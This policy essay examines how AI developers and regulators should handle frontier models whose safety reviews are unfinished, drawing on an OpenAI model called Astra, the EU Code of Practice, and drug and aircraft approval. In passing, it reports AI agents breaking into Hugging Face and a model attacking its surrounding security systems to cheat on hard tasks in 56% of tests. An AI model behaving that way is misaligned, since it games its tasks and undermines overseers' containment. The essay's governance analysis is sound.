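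Other pauses that summer had a different cause. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the slowdown to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra, although Astra had no part in the break-in. The threshold was therefore not the only cause of August's pauses.

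On 18 August, many activities were still on hold until secure systems were ready. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes". OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

One of OpenAI's new monitoring rules calls for a pause even when a security breach is unconfirmed. When the software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

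On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. During testing on the newer version of ExploitBench, which contains 20 serious browser flaws, Astra discovered two others and used them in an attack. In a separate test, it combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was this capable, the release depended on its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences, such as filters and monitoring of suspicious accounts, would have had to stop the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra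 did not try it in any.

OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra that month with its hacking functions restricted. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and a programme for defenders was to follow. The company warned that the protections might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

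The August decision is good evidence that a developer can act before it has proof, but much weaker evidence that it will wait for reviewers. OpenAI's doubt came from unusually strong results, and the company lifted the restrictions as its own security work progressed, without announcing a minimum amount of outside testing that had to finish first. OpenAI counted Astra's good behaviour among its protections, although Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests substantial evidence.

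The case also shows that the framework is ambiguous about when development must halt. Read strictly, it required OpenAI to halt development only once Astra reached Critical, and OpenAI did not declare that until it considered the safeguards adequate. OpenAI could therefore continue some work on Astra throughout August without openly breaking the rule. The framework does require extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, and OpenAI added them. But if only a formal finding triggers the full halt, a developer has a reason to remain uncertain about whether its model has reached Critical.

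Anthropic took a different position that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported Anthropic's claim that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Relying on safeguards can be a sound response to doubt about a model's abilities, as it was for Opus 4, but somebody still has to review whether the safeguards work.

OpenAI's stated position has since moved towards holding models back when their safety is in doubt. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November the company said that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment or from there to release. OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release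 if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI's leaders want shared industry standards that require developers to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the levels.

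### Would acting on doubt catch every model?

As models improve and existing tests become less informative, developers may never be able to rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold in cybersecurity. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". If a rule required a pause whenever a developer could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, a literal reading would have stopped the release because of that uncertainty alone.

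The next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, so the announcement did not contradict the finding about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed faster progress immediately and might miss it again (UA.News, *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*). A developer could therefore act too late if it waits for proof, but it might never release anything if it acts on every doubt.

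But a model covered by such a rule can still be released if suitable safeguards exist. The developer can assume that the model has the capability and apply them. This would save some review capacity, since testers could spend their time attacking the safeguards instead of arguing over whether the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's framework already lets it reuse safeguards from earlier releases, and smaller models derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no new safeguards.

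The restriction can also cover only the area in doubt. Uncertainty about hacking is a reason to withhold Astra's hacking functions, but it needn't stop a hospital from using the model to summarise records. This works better against malicious customers than against a model that might itself attack something, because a model that misbehaves during an ordinary task still has its hacking ability. OpenAI recognised this when it required protection against unauthorised actions both inside the company and after release.

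A margin below the threshold would keep the rule from delaying models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far away" implied such a margin, and Google's early-warning alert creates one. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 and a new model scores 35. After a thorough review, the testers allow 5 points for measurement error and 10 for better tools that users might find, so any score below 45 is acceptable. After a rushed review, they allow 10 and 20, which lowers the limit to 30. The model would then have to wait, but the developer could get it released by paying for better testing. The testers would have to set the allowances before seeing the score, or the developer could bargain over them afterwards.

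A margin below the danger level requires a test that can still distinguish between models in that range. A test on which every new model scores 100% cannot do this. Irregular's FrontierCyber could support a margin, because Astra failed most of its challenges, but only if someone can establish which score corresponds to the real threat. In areas where no better test exists, the objection is right that acting on doubt about a model's capabilities would affect every model of similar strength. Each release would then depend on whether anyone had properly tested the safeguards.

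## What happens by default when a review is unfinished

The hypothetical model Cedar has reached its launch date with clean results from only four of its twenty planned days of biological testing. Whether the developer may now release it depends on the default rule for unfinished reviews. There are four main candidates for that rule.

| Default rule | What it means for Cedar |
|---|---|
| Wait | The developer may not release Cedar until the evaluator finishes. |
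| Release at a deadline | The developer may release Cedar once a fixed period has passed, whether or not the evaluator has finished. |
| Count the gap as uncertainty | The developer may release Cedar only if the risk still looks acceptable after allowing for what the missing tests might have found. |
| Exempt similar models | The developer may release Cedar without outside review if it is close enough to a model that has already been assessed. |

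US federal law imposes none of these, and the testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. The European Union has gone further.

### The European rule

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) combines the uncertainty rule with the exemption for similar models. It covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed the safety chapter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin demanding information, inspecting models and ordering recalls on 2 August 2026.

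Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the Code set the basic rule. For each serious risk, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains what would make the risk acceptable. It then compares the model with these criteria, adding a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people might get around. The developer may go ahead with development, sale or use only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. A developer that has reached no conclusion therefore may not proceed. This puts the burden of proof on showing that the risks are acceptable, as a cautious rule would, but the developer itself decides whether they are.

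Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is similar to a safe one or the developer cannot appoint any evaluators. To use the second exception, the developer must have searched early, "such as through a public call open for 20 business days", and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty from the lack of outside testing when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

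Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluators need, including suitable access, information, computing power and engineering support. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most systemic risks and testing methods. Adding a 20-day public call brings the total to eight weeks, not counting the time needed to negotiate a contract. A developer that starts looking for evaluators two weeks before launch can hardly claim to have searched early, and in 2026 outside testers often had less than two weeks' notice.

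A think tank called interface had argued for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final text is looser because it mentions the 20-day call for assessors only as an example.

The shortage exception applies when a developer fails to appoint an evaluator. It does not mention an evaluator who accepts the job and then runs out of time, as Cedar's did. Cedar's developer would still owe its evaluator adequate time, and the general safety margin would still have to account for the dropped tests. A real case would be harder to judge. OpenAI signed the Code, and SecureBio had four working days with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could reply that 20 days is an example, not a minimum, or that other reviewers examined the biological risks.

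The Code also doesn't specify how much margin a developer should add when a review is missing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a company might apply the Code, includes a hacking tier that a model reaches when it succeeds half the time on challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Suppose a developer's own tests put a new model at five hours, and no outsider has checked the result. If the developer adds 20% for the missing review, the estimate rises to six hours and the model stays below the tier. If the developer doubles the estimate instead, it rises to ten hours, and the tier's safeguards have to be in place before release. The developer could claim that either margin was "appropriate", the Code's word.

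The main check on a developer that chooses a convenient margin is its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measures 7.2 and 7.3, the developer has to justify its margins, explain whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, and describe the access and resources those evaluators had. The AI Office could therefore spot a four-day review even if the public never hears about it.

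No provider appears to have announced using the shortage exception. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a provider would explain its use of the exception in the report to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers need to publish only summaries of these reports, and only when publication would help reduce risks.

Because the requirements for evaluators are still unsettled, it is also hard to verify that no qualified evaluator was available. In March 2025, the European Commission was reportedly building a network that might supply a shortlist of qualified reviewers (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model providers see EU Commission build 'network of evaluators'*). More than a year later, it was still seeking experts for a workshop, tentatively set for 15 July 2026, on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. An official list would make the exception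 much easier to police, since the AI Office could ask everyone on it whether the developer had contacted them.

Some of the missing work can happen after release. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers ordinarily can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The measure has no exception for a shortage of evaluators, although similar models are again exempt. Testing after release can catch a flaw that would take criminals months to exploit, but it is little use if someone exploits the flaw in the first week.

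### Models similar to one already reviewed

Some releases don't need a fresh review, and exempting them can shorten the wait for models that still need a full one. In the queue described earlier, three teams facing 36 releases a year had a mean wait of 154 working days. If six of those releases were exempt, the mean wait for the other 30 would fall to 22 days.

Appendix 2.2 of the Code has three conditions for treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk:

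- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on good, lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. Its developer must also know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

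These conditions work well for a cheaper or slightly faster version of an existing product, but not when the existing model already has the top score on a test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a much more dangerous successor would get the same score and satisfy the benchmark condition, and the developer would have to notice the danger some other way.

Outsiders may also never have tested the reference model to which an exempt model is compared, because it completed the full assessment under the shortage exception or was old enough to qualify without one. Nor does the Code expressly prevent developers from comparing each version only with the one before. Ten successive gains of 3% would compound to 34%, though each might look minor. The exemption would be safer if developers had to compare every new model with the last one that independent evaluators had fully examined.

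If the reference model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped, which is a long time when people are already using the model.

### Release at a deadline or a power to block

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proposals for government oversight. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would eventually require the US government's testing centre to evaluate the abilities and safeguards of the most capable models before public release. The centre would recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a time limit for the evaluation, and if the centre missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

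In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that such a requirement binds a developer only to the extent that the centre has the capacity to carry out reviews. If the centre is overloaded and misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. Khan objects that this reverses the usual precaution, because a model the regulator was too busy to examine is treated the same as one it examined and found nothing wrong with.

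In the earlier queue, three teams that take 20 working days over each review can complete at most 37 or 38 a year. If developers released 60 covered models a year, at least 22 would reach the deadline without a completed review and could then go on sale. Even with 30 releases a year, some reviews would be unfinished at the deadline because launches bunch together. If the deadline is 40 working days, a typical review has to start within 20. Under the same assumptions about random arrivals and varying review times, about 36% of models would still be waiting for their review to start on day 20 if each stayed in the queue until it was reviewed.

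OpenAI's blueprint would make testing mandatory only after the centre had enough expertise and capacity, and would give the centre permanent legal standing, more money and easier hiring. Developers would remain liable for severe harm. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released a model because time ran out might therefore be unable to sell it to the government, which would give it some reason to get the evaluation finished.

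Khan accepts that disclosure and liability could work for most risks, and that keeping a single government censor out of release decisions has real value. But liability does not undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should instead lead to a time-limited extension. This would do little harm when a review is nearly complete. If the shortage of review capacity is permanent, the extension only postpones the same decision by a few weeks.

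Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint came Anthropic's. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that large developers regularly engage an independent evaluator and publish a report on their risks at least every six months. It then sets out possible ways for a government agency to block or deter unsafe releases. One option would let the agency act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
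- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access for a sound evaluation.
- The developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

Only the last violation requires evidence of danger. Under this option, the agency could act against Cedar's developer because the evaluator had four days when it needed twenty, without showing that Cedar could help anyone make a weapon. It is usually much easier to prove that a review is missing than that a model is dangerous. The option also fits a safeguard Anthropic suggests against abuse of the power, which would let the agency act only on the listed violations and never on its own opinion of the risk. Other possible safeguards include making the agency go to court and giving developers a fast appeal.

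The possible remedies are weaker than a simple waiting rule. They include fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Cedar could therefore be on sale before the agency acted, and the ban would apply to its successor. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a firmer position. It compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards. A new aircraft normally can't carry passengers until its safety review is finished, even if the inspectors are busy. Drug regulators have deadlines, but missing one does not ordinarily result in the drug's approval.

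Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Its framework would give developers six months after a law passed to engage an evaluator. Anthropic also suggests increasing the supply through public funding, pooled funding and eventually government evaluators. The framework has no equivalent of the EU's exception for a failed search, so a developer that looked hard and found nobody would have to rely on the agency not to punish it.

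Governments have held models back even without a default rule. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June 2026 the US administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI, an advocacy group, calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants a clear procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a release. It also wants the government to supply independent assurance until a private market develops. Developers could then turn to government reviewers when private evaluators are fully booked, provided the government reviewers have capacity.

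### When waiting is worth its cost

Waiting has a cost, and sometimes it buys very little. A simple rule compares the loss that a completed review is expected to prevent with the cost of the delay:

wait if *p* × *d* × *L* > *c* × *w*

Here *p* is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, *d* is the chance that the review finds the flaw and the developer fixes it, and *L* is the loss if the flaw remains. *c* is the loss from each week of delay, and *w* is the number of weeks.

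Suppose a model has a 2% chance of having a flaw that would cause a $10 billion loss. A review with a 50% chance of catching it prevents an expected loss of $100 million. If each week of delay costs $50 million, waiting is worthwhile for up to two weeks. If the review has only a 10% chance of catching the flaw, it prevents an expected loss of $20 million, and waiting is worthwhile for only about three days.

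| Chance of a flaw | Chance that review catches it | Loss | Expected loss prevented | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | $10 billion | $100 million | 2 weeks |
| 2% | 10% | $10 billion | $20 million | About 3 days |
| 2% | 50% | $200 billion | $2 billion | 40 weeks |
| 2% | 10% | $200 billion | $400 million | 8 weeks |
| 0.1% | 50% | $200 billion | $100 million | 2 weeks |

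All these inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the loss were $10 billion, even a perfect review would barely justify the four weeks that the EU treats as appropriate. If the loss were $200 billion, which is in the range that OpenAI classes as severe in its safety framework, a mediocre review would justify eight weeks.

Under this rule, the decision to pause should also depend on the quality of the testing. A week spent waiting for an evaluator costs $50 million and does not improve the chance of catching the flaw. If Cedar's developer has to wait 22 working days for a team and another 20 for the review, the delay costs about $420 million, more than twice what the best possible review could save in the $10 billion case. Once testing has begun, another week is worth its cost only if it raises the chance of catching the flaw by at least 25 percentage points. Another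 week of short question sets would probably not do this, but a week on the long practical tasks that Cedar's evaluator dropped might.

The calculation also depends on the chance of a flaw, which is largely what the missing review was supposed to establish, and a developer eager to launch will tend to choose a low number. It may be better to calculate how likely a flaw must be for waiting to be worthwhile. For a four-week review with a 50% chance of catching a $10 billion flaw, the threshold is 4%. The developer can then try to convince somebody else that the chance is lower. This may be easy for a slightly improved model and very hard for one with abilities that its predecessors lacked.

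#### Losses that nobody can reverse

The size of the loss depends partly on whether the developer can intervene after release. Suppose it can spot the flaw and withdraw the model soon enough to avoid 80% of a $10 billion loss. The review then protects against only the remaining $2 billion, which justifies a wait of about three days rather than two weeks. But the developer can't recover model weights once users have downloaded them, or take back instructions for making a pathogen once somebody has used them. In such cases the whole loss counts, so the case for waiting is stronger.

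Averages can also mislead when the loss is extreme. The formula assigns the same cost to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion disaster and a certain loss of $10 billion. A government might reasonably prefer the certain loss, because after the disaster nobody could compensate the victims and there would be no later releases whose gains could offset the loss. For such risks, a firm limit on the acceptable probability makes more sense than a calculation of average cost.

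#### The developer's cost and everyone else's

A developer and the public can apply the same formula and reach very different answers. Suppose lawsuits and lost business would cost the developer only $1 billion of the $10 billion loss, and other people would bear the rest. A review with a 50% chance of catching the flaw then saves the developer an expected $10 million, which justifies little more than a day's delay. For society, the same review is still worth $100 million. The delay may also cost society less than it costs the developer. If $30 million of the developer's $50 million weekly loss is business that goes to competitors, the delay costs society $20 million a week, and the review justifies a delay of up to five weeks.

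This is the best argument for having a default rule that the developer did not choose. But the argument does not always support a longer wait. If the model would also give its users $80 million a week in benefits they could not get elsewhere, perhaps by helping hospitals find security flaws before criminals do, the social cost of delay rises to $100 million a week, and waiting is worthwhile for only one week.

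### Who caused the shortage

The developer may be at fault for an unfinished review. It can ask for testers too late, withhold a model version they need or cap their usage so tightly that they can't finish. In the example above, a developer that cut a four-week review to one week would save $150 million in delay costs. If a regulator had an even chance of catching it, a fine would have to exceed $300 million to remove the incentive. Anthropic proposes civil penalties that rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, and these penalties could reach that size.

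The evaluator may instead be responsible for the delay. An agency can lose staff, take on too much work or neglect a company that its political leaders dislike. If the developer has to wait indefinitely, the agency's inaction has the effect of a veto, even though nobody decided that the model was unsafe. The default rules treat the two causes very differently.

| Default rule | If the developer asks late or withholds access | If the evaluator is unavailable |
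|---|---|---|
| Wait | The developer delays its own launch | The evaluator's absence becomes a veto |
| Release at a deadline | The developer benefits, unless the clock starts only when it has given full access | The developer releases an untested model |
| Count the gap as uncertainty | The developer benefits if it can choose a small margin | The developer can release with a wider margin or more safeguards |
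| Exempt similar models | The developer has a reason to exaggerate the similarity | Evaluators can spend their time on models that differ more |

OpenAI's blueprint does not specify when the review period would start. If it started when the developer announced the model, the developer could spend half the period arranging access and still release the model when the period ended. The blueprint lists constraints on the government's centre, but "other constraints" could easily cover a centre that was still waiting for the developer to provide access. Congress could prevent this by starting the period only when the testers had everything the plan required, and pausing it whenever they lost access.

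The Code of Practice handles late requests better, because a developer that did not search early cannot use the shortage exception. It also requires the developer to provide access and lets it rely on an evaluator's assurance that staffing is adequate. That would help Cedar's developer if the evaluator had promised a full team and then failed to provide one. But a developer could still exploit the exception by running a search it meant to fail. It could publish a call for 20 business days with poor pay or terms that no serious evaluator would accept, then report that nobody suitable had applied. To detect this, the AI Office would need to see the terms of the call as well as its dates.

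Anthropic's list of violations treats an evaluator's lack of time the same way whatever the cause. This makes the violation easier to establish, but the remedy should depend on who was responsible. A developer that withheld access could face a fine and a block on release. A short extension and a substitute evaluator would be fairer for a developer that booked a review eight weeks ahead and lost its evaluator a week before launch.

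Sometimes a review is unfinished through no fault of the developer or the institute reviewing the model. For example, the White House's request that developers withhold new models from UK AISI could have left the British review unfinished even if both were willing to complete it. If a strict rule had required developers to wait for the institute's review, one government could have delayed a launch by obstructing another government's testers. A rule that allows an equally qualified substitute would avoid this.

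A workable default might combine several of these rules. Models demonstrably similar to a fully reviewed one would need no new outside review. For other models, the developer would have to book evaluators early, and the review period would include only the time when they had the agreed access. If the evaluators could not finish, the developer would wait through one fixed extension while looking for a substitute. At the end of the extension, someone other than the developer would have to decide, giving reasons, whether the risk was acceptable without the remaining tests, so that running out of time would not by itself cause a release or a further delay.

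Cedar's extension would last sixteen working days, the time its evaluator still needs. The wait could be worthwhile if the evaluator or a substitute could use those days for the long practical tasks. If nobody could, the decision-maker would have to treat Cedar's biological abilities as unknown. The decision-maker could still allow a release if somebody had shown that Cedar's safeguards would work even if those abilities were dangerous.

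## What drug and aircraft approval show about short-staffed review

Drug and aircraft regulators have dealt with unfinished reviews for decades, and people arguing about mandatory AI testing often cite them. Amodei wants AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. In August 2026 David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI czar, called such an agency "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and said China would not accept the same constraints. Amodei said Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage.

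Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that restaurants and carmakers compete vigorously under safety rules, and that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. Neither point addresses the queue for approval, because a health inspector doesn't have to approve each new dish before a restaurant serves it, and a labelling rule needn't delay a launch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a better test of Sacks's prediction because it must approve each new drug before anyone can market it.

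### Fees, reviewers and target dates

Before 1992 the FDA had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and its critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, passed that year, drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to target dates. From 1997 it aimed to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of urgent ones within six.

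According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), the fees covered 7% of the programme's costs in 1993 and 75% in 2023, when the programme employed the equivalent of 4,807 full-time staff. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4 million in 2024. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps public funding above a set level, so Congress can't simply replace that funding with fees.

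The bargain sped up reviews. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The 1992 fees did not cover generic drugs, and a backlog of generic applications built up. Congress introduced fees for generics in 2012, and within five years the FDA had acted on 98% of that backlog.

But fees don't guarantee that the reviewers stay. The FDA lost many staff in 2025 and still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Drug companies have asked why spending on fee-funded salaries rose in a year of staff cuts (Eglovitch, 2026, *PDUFA VIII*). The FDA nevertheless proposes to keep the same targets for reviewing new drugs from 2028 to 2032, Eglovitch reported in August.

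If the FDA misses a target date, the drug stays off the market. Pink Sheet's *Avoiding Drug Review Limbo* describes applications left without a new date and industry executives who wanted the FDA to at least announce one. Most of the pressure therefore falls on the agency, which could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it misses too many targets. Once a date has passed, the application can no longer count towards the annual target, so the FDA has less reason to hurry.

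The companies that pay also negotiate the targets for review speed with the FDA every five years, and Congress has generally accepted the results unchanged. Some critics worry that depending on this money could make the agency's scientists less impartial.

### Decisions made just before the deadline

The target dates clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covers 1,034 drugs the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. For urgent drugs with a six-month target, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a drug still under review in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, that likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the targets existed. When the target for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, the peak moved with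 it, which is hard to explain except by the deadline.

It is less certain whether the rush let through more dangerous drugs. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved shortly before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. It found that serious problems later emerged with 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others. These problems included withdrawals for safety reasons and new "black box" warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label.

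The FDA challenged the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected problem rates of 15% for 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% for 226 others. The odds of a problem are the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one. Calculated from the percentages, the ratio of the first group's odds to the second's fell from about 5.3 to about 3.4 after the correction.

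The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 problem drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other. At the other group's rate, the near-deadline group would have had four or five, so the excess is about nine drugs. With numbers this small, disagreement over a few warnings can change the result considerably.

In the 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues tested the link again on 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the urgency of the review, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. The odds ratio was 3.27 for new black box warnings and 6.92 for safety withdrawals. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that this analysis also contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After cleaning the data and adjusting for more factors, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli, an FDA economist,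 had also criticised the 2008 study, so he had a stake in the answer, but Carpenter had conceded some of the agency's earlier corrections.

Evidence from other countries makes the link more plausible. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than twice the monthly average. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. In the American and European safety data, drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, especially when the regulator had approved few drugs earlier in the year.

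Widely used drugs get more side-effect reports because more people take them, so this measure is also imperfect. The December rush doesn't match any of the regulators' official deadlines, so abolishing a deadline might not stop reviewers from hurrying to finish pending reviews. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some drugs from busy periods a second review before final approval.

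An AI testing centre judged on meeting deadlines would probably also make many of its decisions just before them. It would have even more reason to rush if it lost its say over a release once the deadline passed, as under OpenAI's proposal.

### When government funding lapses

Congress can stop the FDA from accepting new drug applications without dismissing any reviewers. When US government funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, the FDA stopped accepting applications that required a fee because it had no legal authority to collect that year's fees. RAPS (2025) attributed the shutdown partly to a dispute over health-insurance subsidies and Medicaid, which was unrelated to the safety of any drug.

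Most FDA staff could keep working during the shutdown. Hogan Lovells' *What an FY 2026 federal government shutdown will mean for FDA* reported that the agency expected to keep 13,872 employees, or 86%, many of them paid from sources such as fees left over from earlier years. At the end of October, the FDA was still accepting applications that needed no fee, including some from small businesses, according to The Pharma Letter's *Non-fee FDA submissions update* (2025). It could review these until the leftover money ran out. A large company with a new drug had to wait because its application required a fee, even though reviewers were available.

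The problem could recur soon, because the current stopgap funding expires on 11 December 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). A funding lapse at the US government's AI testing centre would not stop an AI release today, because the testing is voluntary. If Congress made the tests compulsory, it would have to decide whether developers must delay releases until a shutdown ends.

### What waiting costs patients

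The best evidence for Sacks's side is the FDA's record before it had enough reviewers. Reviews took 33 months on average, which kept some useful drugs from patients for years, and the backlog of generics delayed cheaper versions of drugs already on sale. The Mercatus Center argues that strict approval also leads companies to develop fewer drugs. This effect is harder to verify than a delay, because nobody can count the drugs that companies never tried to make. Mercatus accepts that lax approval can let unsafe or ineffective drugs onto the market.

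Faster review may be worth some extra harm. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed approvals caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not measure how many patients benefited from the same drugs. They wrote that hurried review might even do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious.

Amodei makes much the same complaint about medicines as Sacks. He says drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory process, and expects AI to produce so many new ones that they will "jam or overload" it. Most of that time is spent gathering evidence, so hiring more FDA reviewers would not eliminate it. He suggests that regulators accept computer simulations in place of some experiments once the simulations are reliable. His preference for lighter review of medicines and stricter review of AI is consistent, because he thinks frontier models pose greater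 risks. But an AI regulator would also become overloaded if its staff did not grow with the number of models.

### Letting the manufacturer check its own aircraft

The FAA has long made up for its limited staff by delegating. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to check designs against safety rules on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised them. Delegation gives the FAA help from engineers who know the aircraft well, and it lets the FAA's own staff concentrate on the riskiest features if they know which features those are.

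FAA reviewers did not know enough about the Boeing 737 MAX. Its new software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on data from a single sensor. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but that key certification engineers did not.

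An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to make its own assessment of Boeing's plans for checking it. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees doing work the FAA had delegated. In September 2020 the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, as well as poor FAA oversight. The committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency.

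A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical. In January 2020 it defended delegation and doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. The FAA had instead reviewed the MAX as a new version of a 1960s design, so it concentrated on what had changed.

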